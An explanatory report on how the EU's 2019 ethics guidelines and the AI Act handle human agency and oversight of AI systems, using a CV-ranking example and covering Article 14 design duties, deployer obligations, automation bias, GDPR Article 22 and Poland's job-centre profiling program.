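# Human agency and oversight in the EU's 2019 AI ethics guidelines and the AI Act

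## What the 2019 guidelines ask and what the AI Act made law

Human agency and oversight is the first of seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence that an expert group of the European Commission published in April 2019. Human agency is a person's ability to make their own informed decisions when using, or being affected by, an AI system. Human oversight means that people watch an AI system in use and can understand, overrule or stop it. The 2019 requirement was voluntary, but five years later Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act made oversight a legal duty for the systems the EU considers high-risk. Several other articles of the Act cover parts of human agency.

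Suppose a woman applies for a job at a logistics firm, along with 400 other people. Software scores every CV against the job description and shows a recruiter the twenty best matches. He reads those and invites six people to interview. The woman ranks 143rd, and a week later she gets a short email turning her down.

Her agency is at stake because she cannot make an informed decision about what to do next. She may not know that software ranked her, so she does not think to ask whether it misread her foreign diploma. The recruiter's agency is at stake too, because although he formally made the decision, he chose among the people the software showed him. Whether the choice was really his depends on whether he knows what the score measures and has the time and authority to open file number 143. Even if he does, he may never open it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's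 output automatically or too much.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also gives hiring as an example of why Europe needed a law, because it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when nobody can find out why a system reached its result.

### The 2019 requirement

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members from 28 countries. Its first task was to write ethics guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an insider's account, since Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission. Governments and institutes were already producing many lists of AI principles, and the members wanted guidelines that developers could act on. They worried that signing up to voluntary guidelines might otherwise become an "empty PR-exercise". A draft in December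 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the final text followed on 8 April 2019.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) moves from four abstract ethical principles to seven requirements and then to a concrete checklist. Human agency and oversight, one of these requirements, is based on the principle of respect for human autonomy and has three parts.

For systems that could harm fundamental rights such as equal treatment or privacy, the group wanted an impact assessment before development begins. The assessment should establish whether developers can reduce the risks or, failing that, justify them as necessary in a democratic society. The group also wanted a channel through which outsiders could report problems. For the ranking tool, this means asking early, while the idea is still easy to drop, whether a model trained on past hires will rank women or disabled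 candidates lower.

On human agency, the group wrote that users should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. It warned about systems that steer behaviour through manipulation, deception, herding or conditioning that people find hard to detect. It also called one right key to user autonomy, the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already contained that right. The word "users" fits the recruiter, who works with the tool, much better than the applicant, who never sees it.

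For human oversight the group described three models:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The recruiter confirms or changes each rejection before it goes out.
- Human-on-the-loop: a person monitors the running system and can intervene without taking part in each decision. The software sends the rejections itself while someone watches the pattern and can halt it. The group's own definition adds intervention during the design of the system, which everyday use of the term tends to leave out.
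- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's whole activity and effects, including the economic and social ones, and decide when, how and whether to use it. The head of personnel decides that the firm will not rank applicants by software for this vacancy, or at all.

The group thought that human intervention in every decision, known as the human-in-the-loop model, was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It did not explain why, but a bank's fraud filter illustrates the problem. The filter blocks card payments in a fraction of a second, and an employee who had to confirm each block would either hold up the queue at the till or click through without looking. The group therefore added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This rule is sensible, but the group did not specify how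 much more is needed, so a firm that takes its recruiters out of the process has to guess how much more testing to do.

The checklist at the end of the guidelines turned all this into questions for developers and deployers. Who is the "human in control", and when and with what tools can that person intervene? Have you taken safeguards against overconfidence in the system, or overreliance on it, at work? Is there a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation? Anyone building oversight today could start from these questions. According to the European Commission, organisations tried the list out from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the group presented a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. Organisations that use ALTAI assess their own answers.

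### What became law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators acknowledged the guidelines in recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. There they listed all seven requirements, described them as non-binding, and encouraged companies and standards bodies to take them into account. They summarized human agency and oversight in one sentence about AI as a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control. The summary omits the impact assessment and the three models.

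The AI Act adopted the 2019 guidelines' request for human oversight more fully than their other requests. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. It also names automation bias, so the law now addresses the risk of overreliance covered by the 2019 checklist. The guidelines applied to AI systems in general, but Article 14 applies only to high-risk ones, so it doesn't require oversight of a shopping assistant or a music recommender.

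The AI Act has no article on human agency. The closest is Article 5, which lists banned practices and has applied since February 2025. Its first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A separate ban covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The 2019 guidelines call for AI that helps people make better choices according to their own goals. Article 5 bans only the worst ways of leading people to choose badly, so an app that steers its users into mildly bad choices can still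 be legal under the Act.

Article 50 sets disclosure duties that extend beyond high-risk systems. Providers must build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and deployers must label deepfakes. As COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of what happened to the deadlines for high-risk systems. They do little for the applicant in the example, because she never talks to the ranking tool. She must instead be notified under Article 26, which requires employers and other deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

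The fundamental rights impact assessment became Article 27, but the Act changed who does it and when. The group wanted it done before development. The Act requires it just before first use, and only from some deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be harmed and how, how they will carry out human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong, and then notify the authorities. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants must therefore do an assessment, but the logistics firm would not have to, even with the same software and the same applicants. Some early scrutiny remains, because developers of high-risk systems must analyse risks to fundamental rights as part of risk management under Article 9. However, that is a product-safety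 exercise, and it seems unlikely to lead a vendor to conclude that the product should not exist.

The group's idea that people should be able to challenge a system survives mainly in Article 86, which lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses (except critical infrastructure) and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation would be useful to the applicant, who could learn that software ranked her 143rd and that the recruiter looked only at the top twenty. But she has to know that there is something to ask about and then request the explanation, and Article 86 does not oblige the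 firm to look at her file again.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), weakened the requirements a little further. Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Providers and deployers must now only take measures to support that understanding. The reason given was the burden on smaller companies. The change mostly hurts people like the recruiter when they use tools outside the high-risk class, where the Act requires no trained overseer.

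So the law gives the applicant some information, but most of it comes late and some comes only on request. While a bad ranking can still be corrected, her protection depends largely on whether the recruiter is able and willing to disagree with the software.

### Who has duties, and for which systems

The Act divides the work between two roles. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software vendor is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer. The recruiter is neither, but the firm may make him its overseer by assigning human oversight to him.

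A company that uses AI can become a provider without realising it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this happens when a company uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, for instance by building an agent on top of a chatbot to sift CVs. The company then has all of a provider's obligations, including designing the system so that people can oversee it.

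The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk in either of two cases. In the first, it is a product regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party safety assessment. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. That list is closed and covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration.

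Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, vendors of ranking tools cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that their software only recommends and a person decides. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because the class depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, which a person at the end of the process does not change. The Commission applies this to a tool almost identical to the one in the example. The tool scores candidates and produces a "top 5", which recruiters can review, override or supplement, but it is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Another example is a background-check tool whose risk labels can eliminate candidates before anyone reads their files. The Commission observes that human review is formally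 part of that process, but the system's output heavily influences who advances.

The rule is surely right. If having a human in the loop took a system out of the high-risk class, vendors would add a confirmation button to qualify. The systems that most need real oversight would then be exempt from the article that requires it, because of oversight nobody had checked.

There is a narrower way out. Under Article 6(3) a provider can exempt an Annex III system that does one of four modest things:

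1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It performs a preparatory task.

The type and degree of human involvement can help to show that a system fits one of these descriptions, but they play no other part in the classification. A tool that drafts a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, while one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is high-risk. CV parsers and interview schedulers can also be exempt, as Data Protection Report notes, although their providers must document the reasoning and register the system. No system that profiles people can use the exemption, and it is difficult to imagine a tool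 that scores applicants for suitability without profiling them.

A vendor could still cite Article 6(3), which concerns systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and argue that the tool has no material influence if the recruiter truly makes up his own mind. The Commission's draft guidelines seem to rule this out, since they treat the four conditions as exhaustive. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to Arendt's *AI Act* timeline, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that adoption was due by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version.

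### When the duties start

Providers and deployers of Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the date for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

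The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess compliance were behind schedule. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. Without one, each provider has to work out alone what a duty such as effective oversight requires. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

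The amendment also slightly narrowed the high-risk class. An AI component counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Components that merely assist the user, improve performance or add convenience do not count.

The rejected applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. On a natural reading, she therefore cannot rely on that right before December 2027.

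She may have to wait longer than that if the tool is old. In the general part of its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes a transitional rule for systems already on the market before a cut-off date, which was 2 August 2026 in the Act's original wording. These systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private firm that bought its ranking software early and never has it significantly redesigned could keep using it without ever having a duty under Article 14.

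## Designing a system that people can oversee

A vendor that releases a new ranking tool once the high-risk rules apply has to consider the recruiter while designing it, because a provider's design duty under Article 14 includes the interface the recruiter will use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no amendment, so the Omnibus postponed this duty without changing its wording.

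Recital 73 says that, where appropriate, providers should build in operational limits that the system cannot override and make sure that it responds to its human operator. They should also give the overseer enough guidance to decide whether, when and how to intervene.

### Deciding what people should watch for

Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It therefore makes sense to start by listing the risks that remain. Suppose the ranking tool misreads foreign diplomas. The vendor should first try to fix this with better data and testing. If the tool still fails on diplomas from a few small countries, the vendor can leave the recruiter to manage that remaining risk, provided the tool shows him which files are affected. A vendor that skipped the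 fix and told recruiters to check every diploma would be using people to compensate for a defect it could have removed.

The list must also include misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will probably treat the twenty top-ranked applicants as the only candidates, regardless of the instructions in the manual. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to draw up questions for providers. To answer them, a provider has to match each risk and each foreseeable misuse to a particular oversight measure. This is useful because a provider that has written "human review" beside every risk will see that it has not yet decided what the human should look for.

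### Building measures in or leaving them to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor of the ranking tool could build in a lock that holds back each rejection until someone has opened the file, or it could write in the instructions that a second recruiter should read a sample of rejected files every week. If the tool sends rejections by itself, the case for the lock is much stronger, because the weekly sample catches mistakes only after applicants have received their emails.

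A vendor cannot know whether the customer has a second recruiter, but it may be tempted to rely on instructions alone because they cost it almost nothing. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), blurs the choice between built-in measures and instructions. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 summarises the paragraph as a duty on the provider to supply measures and on the deployer to implement them, although a lock built into the product leaves the deployer nothing to implement. It seems better to build in whatever the software can enforce and to leave to the deployer only what takes local knowledge or staff. Even then, as Punzi and colleagues point out, the provider should ask whether the deployer can feasibly do it. For example, a firm that bought software to avoid reading 400 files will not follow an instruction to read them all.

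### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For each item, a provider can easily build a feature that looks right in a sales demonstration but gives overseers little help in actual use.

Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. A figure such as "94% accurate" on the start screen does not help the recruiter do this, because he cannot tell whether the CV in front of him is among the 6% that the system gets wrong. The system could help him by flagging every CV that falls outside what the vendor tested, such as one in an untested language. In AESIA's example of a system that grants social aid, staff can see how often its predictions of social exclusion came true and whether it treats similar families alike. A hiring tool could show how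 its top-ranked candidates did at interview, although this would leave out good candidates who were ranked low and never interviewed.

Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias. If a vendor only adds a line under the results warning that AI can make mistakes, users will probably stop reading it within days. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system produces wrong outputs on purpose to test users' judgement and how far they trust it. A recruiter who approves a planted candidate without the required driving licence learns that he relies on the system too much, which a warning would not have shown him. The vendor must keep planted errors from affecting real decisions. Punzi and colleagues mention other methods, including showing several alternatives instead of one recommendation, and adding friction, which means making the user do some work before accepting an output.

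To interpret an output correctly, the recruiter needs to know what produced it. AESIA and Punzi and colleagues both suggest counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result. For example, the applicant would have ranked 31st instead of 143rd if the tool had recognised her diploma. If a language model instead writes a fluent paragraph after the event about her "limited relevant experience", the explanation may have little to do with how the tool reached the score, even though it looks more helpful. Punzi and colleagues warn providers that explanations from a third party's general-purpose model may be unreliable. Decimals can also mislead, so when two candidates score 81.3 and 81.1, the instructions should explain whether the difference means anything.

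The Act then lists several ways to disagree with the system. The recruiter can decide not to use it, disregard an output, override it by substituting another, or reverse it, which in ordinary language means undoing something that has already taken effect. An override button beside each of the twenty candidates on the screen does little to make this possible, since the recruiter's most important disagreement may concern someone who is not on the screen. A button that requires a written justification, when agreeing takes one click, also does little. The recruiter needs to be able to open file 143, correct the misread diploma and have the tool rank everyone again. If the tool also holds rejection emails for two days, he can still change his mind before they go out.

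Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure. In the recruiter's tool, the button should hold the queue and list the applicants already processed, so that someone can decide what to do about them. It is worthless if it only closes the window while rejections continue to go out. In physical systems, the safe state may not be "off". For example, cutting the power to a large water pump can send a pressure surge through the pipes.

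### When a person would be too slow

A person can have all five abilities and still act too late. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps and valves of a water plant to keep the pressure in the mains at a safe level, and a trained operator oversees it with an alarm and a working override. A fault makes the system raise the pressure, and a pipe bursts 30 seconds later. The alarm sounds 5 seconds after the fault, and the operator then needs 10 seconds to notice it, 12 to understand what is wrong and 8 to act. The operator's response is complete 35 seconds after the fault, which is 5 seconds after the pipe bursts.

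Even an instant alarm would leave no margin, because the operator needs 30 seconds to act on it and has only 30 seconds. The alarm therefore has to come before the dangerous fault, for example when the readings from two pressure sensors begin to diverge. If there is no such early sign, the system must go to a safe state by itself, perhaps by opening a relief valve and running the pumps at a fixed low speed. The operator then checks what happened and decides when to restart. Recital 75 mentions fail-safe plans of this kind under technical robustness. If the provider can offer neither an early alarm nor an automatic safe state, it should not put the system on the market for this use.

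The 35-second figure is also based on one alarm and an operator at the desk. The provider should repeat the calculation for a night shift with three alarms at once.

### The draft standard and the Spanish guide

European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3, that would help providers do this work. The German standards institute, DIN, sells the draft from 105.20 euros and publishes the contents list for free in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). After the objectives, the list covers the identification of risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, the selection and documentation of measures, and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Each of these points would apply to the water plant. The list also has a separate heading for "Overload and conflict".

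The draft then divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their usual meanings, none of the measures would save the pipe as the plant now stands. Reviewing logs can only improve later settings, and responding to an alarm takes 35 seconds. An operator who watched the pressure curve constantly might cut most of the 10 seconds that noticing takes, but few people can keep watching for a whole shift.

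Later headings cover measures for the deployer (including limits on residual risk), awareness of automation bias and testing for it, and the interpretation of outputs. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own heading, as does the transition to a safe state. However, the headings alone don't show what each section requires. "Reaction timeframe", for example, could introduce a calculation like the one above or merely an instruction to think about time.

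Providers cannot rely on the draft yet. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), human oversight was part of a broader draft in February that also covered logging and transparency. By July it had become a separate document, which Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed as under development. DIN published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. As of early December 2026, no final version appears to have been published.

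The standard could come quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track in which the standards bodies skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and leave the comments for the next version. The first edition may therefore keep faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Even a negative result need not cause a very long delay. The draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but the final standard was out by July.

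For now, AESIA's guide offers more practical detail. It grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the rules, and AESIA last revised it in December 2025. The guide follows the order of Article 14's paragraphs and proposes five groups of measures, covering transparent design, an interface for oversight, a governance model with training, forced errors, and arrangements for people in or on the loop, but it has no group for reaction time. In its example of an insulin pump, a broken sensor leads the system to propose a wrong dose, and the safeguard is a doctor who supervises the prescription. A provider following the order of the draft standard would first ask how soon the wrong dose would do harm and whether any doctor could look at it by then. A small company could sensibly use the Spanish guide for its screens and training, but it should first work out how much time a person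 would have to react.

### Two people for a face match

Remote biometric identification systems identify people by comparing, for example, a face in a crowd with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count. Article 14(5) also bars deployers of these systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

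Suppose a football stadium uses cameras to find banned fans, and two guards check each match. If the second guard sees that the first has already clicked "confirmed", she may not make an independent judgement. A better design hides the first guard's answer until the second has given hers, and prevents the match from triggering any action before then. The draft standard has one heading on preventing unreviewed identifications by technical means and another on the independence of reviewers. Recital 73 is less strict, since one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications.

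The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation. An exception for a real emergency is easy to defend, but it is hard to see why a second check would be disproportionate when the suspect is already in custody and a colleague is in the next room.

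### The dispute over automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they are critical of how it addresses that bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. They also see a considerable risk that providers will read this as a duty simply to notify overseers, in which case the warning line under the ranking would be enough.

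Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act divides responsibility unevenly. Psychologists trace automation bias to interface design, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The vendor controls the interface and the instructions, but the logistics firm sets the recruiter's workload. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, not in Article 26, which covers deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read a similar duty into Article 26, but that possibility gives firms little certainty about their obligations today.

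Enforcement would be difficult too, because a single bad decision rarely proves bias and people may disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a vendor sees a sign of unfairness when the selection rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. If the firm invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The firm may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law does not bind it to the vendor's threshold. This makes it hard to establish whether the recruiter relied too much on the tool or simply agreed with it.

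There is still a good case for flexible wording. Article 14 covers insulin pumps as well as CV-screening tools, and planted errors that are acceptable in recruitment could kill a patient. People also sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate, and nobody knows very well how this tendency interacts with automation bias. If the law only demanded less automation bias, a vendor could comply by making users doubt everything, and good candidates would lose places that the tool had rightly given them. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge the danger of overcorrection and propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, which can change without a new law.

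Although the wording about the means is flexible, Article 14(1) still requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this word loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether the awareness measures worked. They seem right, and a vendor that has never checked whether anyone reads its warning should not expect the warning to satisfy the article.

They doubted that standards bodies would be keen to require every provider to test for automation bias. The draft standard has a heading for such testing, but awareness and testing together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method. Responsibility will also remain unevenly divided, since DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is unlikely to reduce the recruiter's workload much.

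### Overseers outside the process, and agents

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 14 calls for someone on the loop. They define "in the loop" and "on the loop" more strictly than the 2019 guidelines did. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without her, and on the loop if the process runs without her but she can change its course. Someone who must click "approve" before each rejection goes out is in the loop, but she may click without looking. On this view, oversight requires a person who is prepared for the task and in a position to notice trouble and step in.

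The vendor therefore cannot treat a compulsory click as evidence of oversight. The recruiter in the example chooses whom to invite and is also supposed to monitor the tool. Baum and Laux think the first role can take away the distance he needs for the second. They suggest having someone else review patterns across many decisions, or having the system show where his judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

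Baum and Laux's argument goes a little too far as a reading of the Act. The two-person check in Article 14(5) is a gate by their own definition, yet the legislators put it in the article on human oversight. Baum and Laux do say they are not trying to explain the Act's terms. The distinction is still valuable as design advice, above all for AI agents, which may take many steps before anyone sees a result.

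Suppose the vendor replaces the ranking tool with an agent that searches for candidates online, writes to them, asks questions and drops those who do not reply within two days. After 300 steps it presents a shortlist. The Act's definition of an AI system counts content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, so each message and each dropped candidate could well be an output that the recruiter, as overseer, must be able to override or reverse. On a narrower reading, which the Act does not require, only the shortlist is an output, and the recruiter can override only the last step. But if the vendor makes the recruiter approve all 300 steps, he will soon approve them without checking.

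Baum and Laux also describe oversight in which people set the limits in advance. Nobody can correct a car's automatic emergency brake while it is braking, but someone can decide beforehand how sensitive it should be. Baum and Laux suggest that this approach may still work for agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. It also fits recital 73, which refers to limits that the system cannot override. The vendor could let the agent search freely, require a person's approval for the first message to each candidate, and technically prevent the agent from dropping anyone.

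Limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because people must be able to oversee the system during use and interrupt it. The recruiter also needs a record he can follow of the agent's steps, an alert when it reaches a limit, and a way to stop it without leaving a batch of invitations half sent. If the vendor cannot tell him what state the agent will be in after he stops it, the agent should take fewer steps before a person checks its work.

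## Assigning reviewers and preventing rubber-stamp approval

Once the logistics firm buys the ranking tool, someone has to use the controls the vendor built into it. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the firm's duties as a deployer, which apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

### The deployer's duties

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these words, so the firm must decide what they mean for each job. The recruiter is competent if he can judge a driver's CV without the tool. His training should cover the tool's known weaknesses, such as its handling of foreign diplomas. He has authority if he can invite the woman ranked 143rd without asking anyone. He has support if he has time to open her file and a colleague to call when the tool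 behaves strangely.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows whom the recruiter reports to, but not whether he could overrule the tool when he is busy. A written list of what he may decide alone would be better evidence, especially alongside a work plan that gives him time to make those decisions.

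The 2026 amendment softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 but left Article 26 unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The firm therefore cannot cite Article 4 to justify leaving the recruiter who oversees the tool untrained. The softer duty does apply to the people around the recruiter, such as the manager who sets his targets. This is unfortunate, because a manager who does not understand the tool is more likely to complain when the recruiter departs from its output.

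The firm must use the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If these require a second recruiter to read a sample of rejected files every week, the firm has to find one. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum number of reviewers or minutes per file. Where the firm controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the firm pastes in an old job description with an outdated requirement for a forklift licence, the tool will push good applicants down the list, and a recruiter who reads only the top of the list will not notice.

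The firm must also monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. Suppose the recruiter sees that four experienced dispatchers with diplomas from the same country all rank near the bottom. If this gives the firm reason to think that the tool may endanger fundamental rights even when people use it correctly, it must suspend use, without waiting for proof, and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The firm should decide beforehand who may switch the tool off and how it will fill vacancies without it, because otherwise the recruiter will be under pressure to keep it running.

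Before employers use a high-risk system at the workplace, they must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. This would apply if the firm also ranked its own drivers for promotion. The firm must inform applicants too, but one line in the job advertisement might be enough, and the woman would not learn from it that she came 143rd.

The compliance company Standard Intelligence puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A large firm with a turnover of 2 billion euros could face a fine of up to 60 million euros, and a small firm with a turnover of 20 million euros could face one of up to 600,000 euros.

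### When a human signature does not count

The applicant already has some protection before December 2027 under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

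Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee simply approve every result. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the example, the recruiter reads the top twenty files and nobody opens the other 380. The rejection of those 380 applicants looks like a solely automated decision, however carefully he reads the twenty.

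The Court of Justice of the EU went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the score to banks. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that a court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA could reply that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

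The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision in these circumstances. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also saw a gap in protection if Article 22 did not apply to the score, because the bank would make the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The credit agency therefore has to comply with Article 22, not just the lender, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

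So a reviewer's final signature does not settle whether a person made the decision. A bank clerk may have full authority to grant a loan, but if she refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score can count as the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells employers scores for job applicants. It is less clear how it applies when a vendor only runs the software on the employer's behalf, though the employer would still have to answer for its own decisions. The Court also did not define "strongly". A careful reviewer may agree with a good tool most of the time, so frequent agreement alone cannot prove that no person is deciding.

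In November 2025, the Commission proposed widening Article 22's contract exception for automated decisions, so that companies could rely on it even if a person could have taken the decision instead. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 was a separate law and did not contain this change. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the proposal. Even if they do, it would not change how the law treats token reviewers.

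### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres across Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups. A counsellor could change the result before approving it, so a human formally made every decision.

The program was little more than a points table, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstruct in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* It had 24 questions. Eight were filled in automatically from registration data such as age and education, and the counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, and more points meant that a person was supposedly harder to employ. Being a woman added one point, and thinking that the job centre should find you work added seven. A total above 22 put a person in the second group, and a total above 59 in the third.

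The third group contained about a third of the unemployed. People in this group had no right to regular help, such as training or subsidised jobs, and job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for them.

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result from the program at least once, but that together they changed only 0.58% of all results. Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, which took time, but did not have to explain agreeing with the program. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them.

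Counsellors also had little time to think. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers also discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

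Trust in the program alone cannot explain why counsellors rarely overrule it. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called the program useless for their everyday work, yet counsellors left more than 99% of its results unchanged.

The 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also shape a result through the answers they entered. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), some counsellors treated the computer as the real decision-maker, while others adjusted the result to what the unemployed person wanted. This influence was hardly a safeguard, because unemployed people could not see which answers the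 counsellor had ticked and had no separate appeal against the result.

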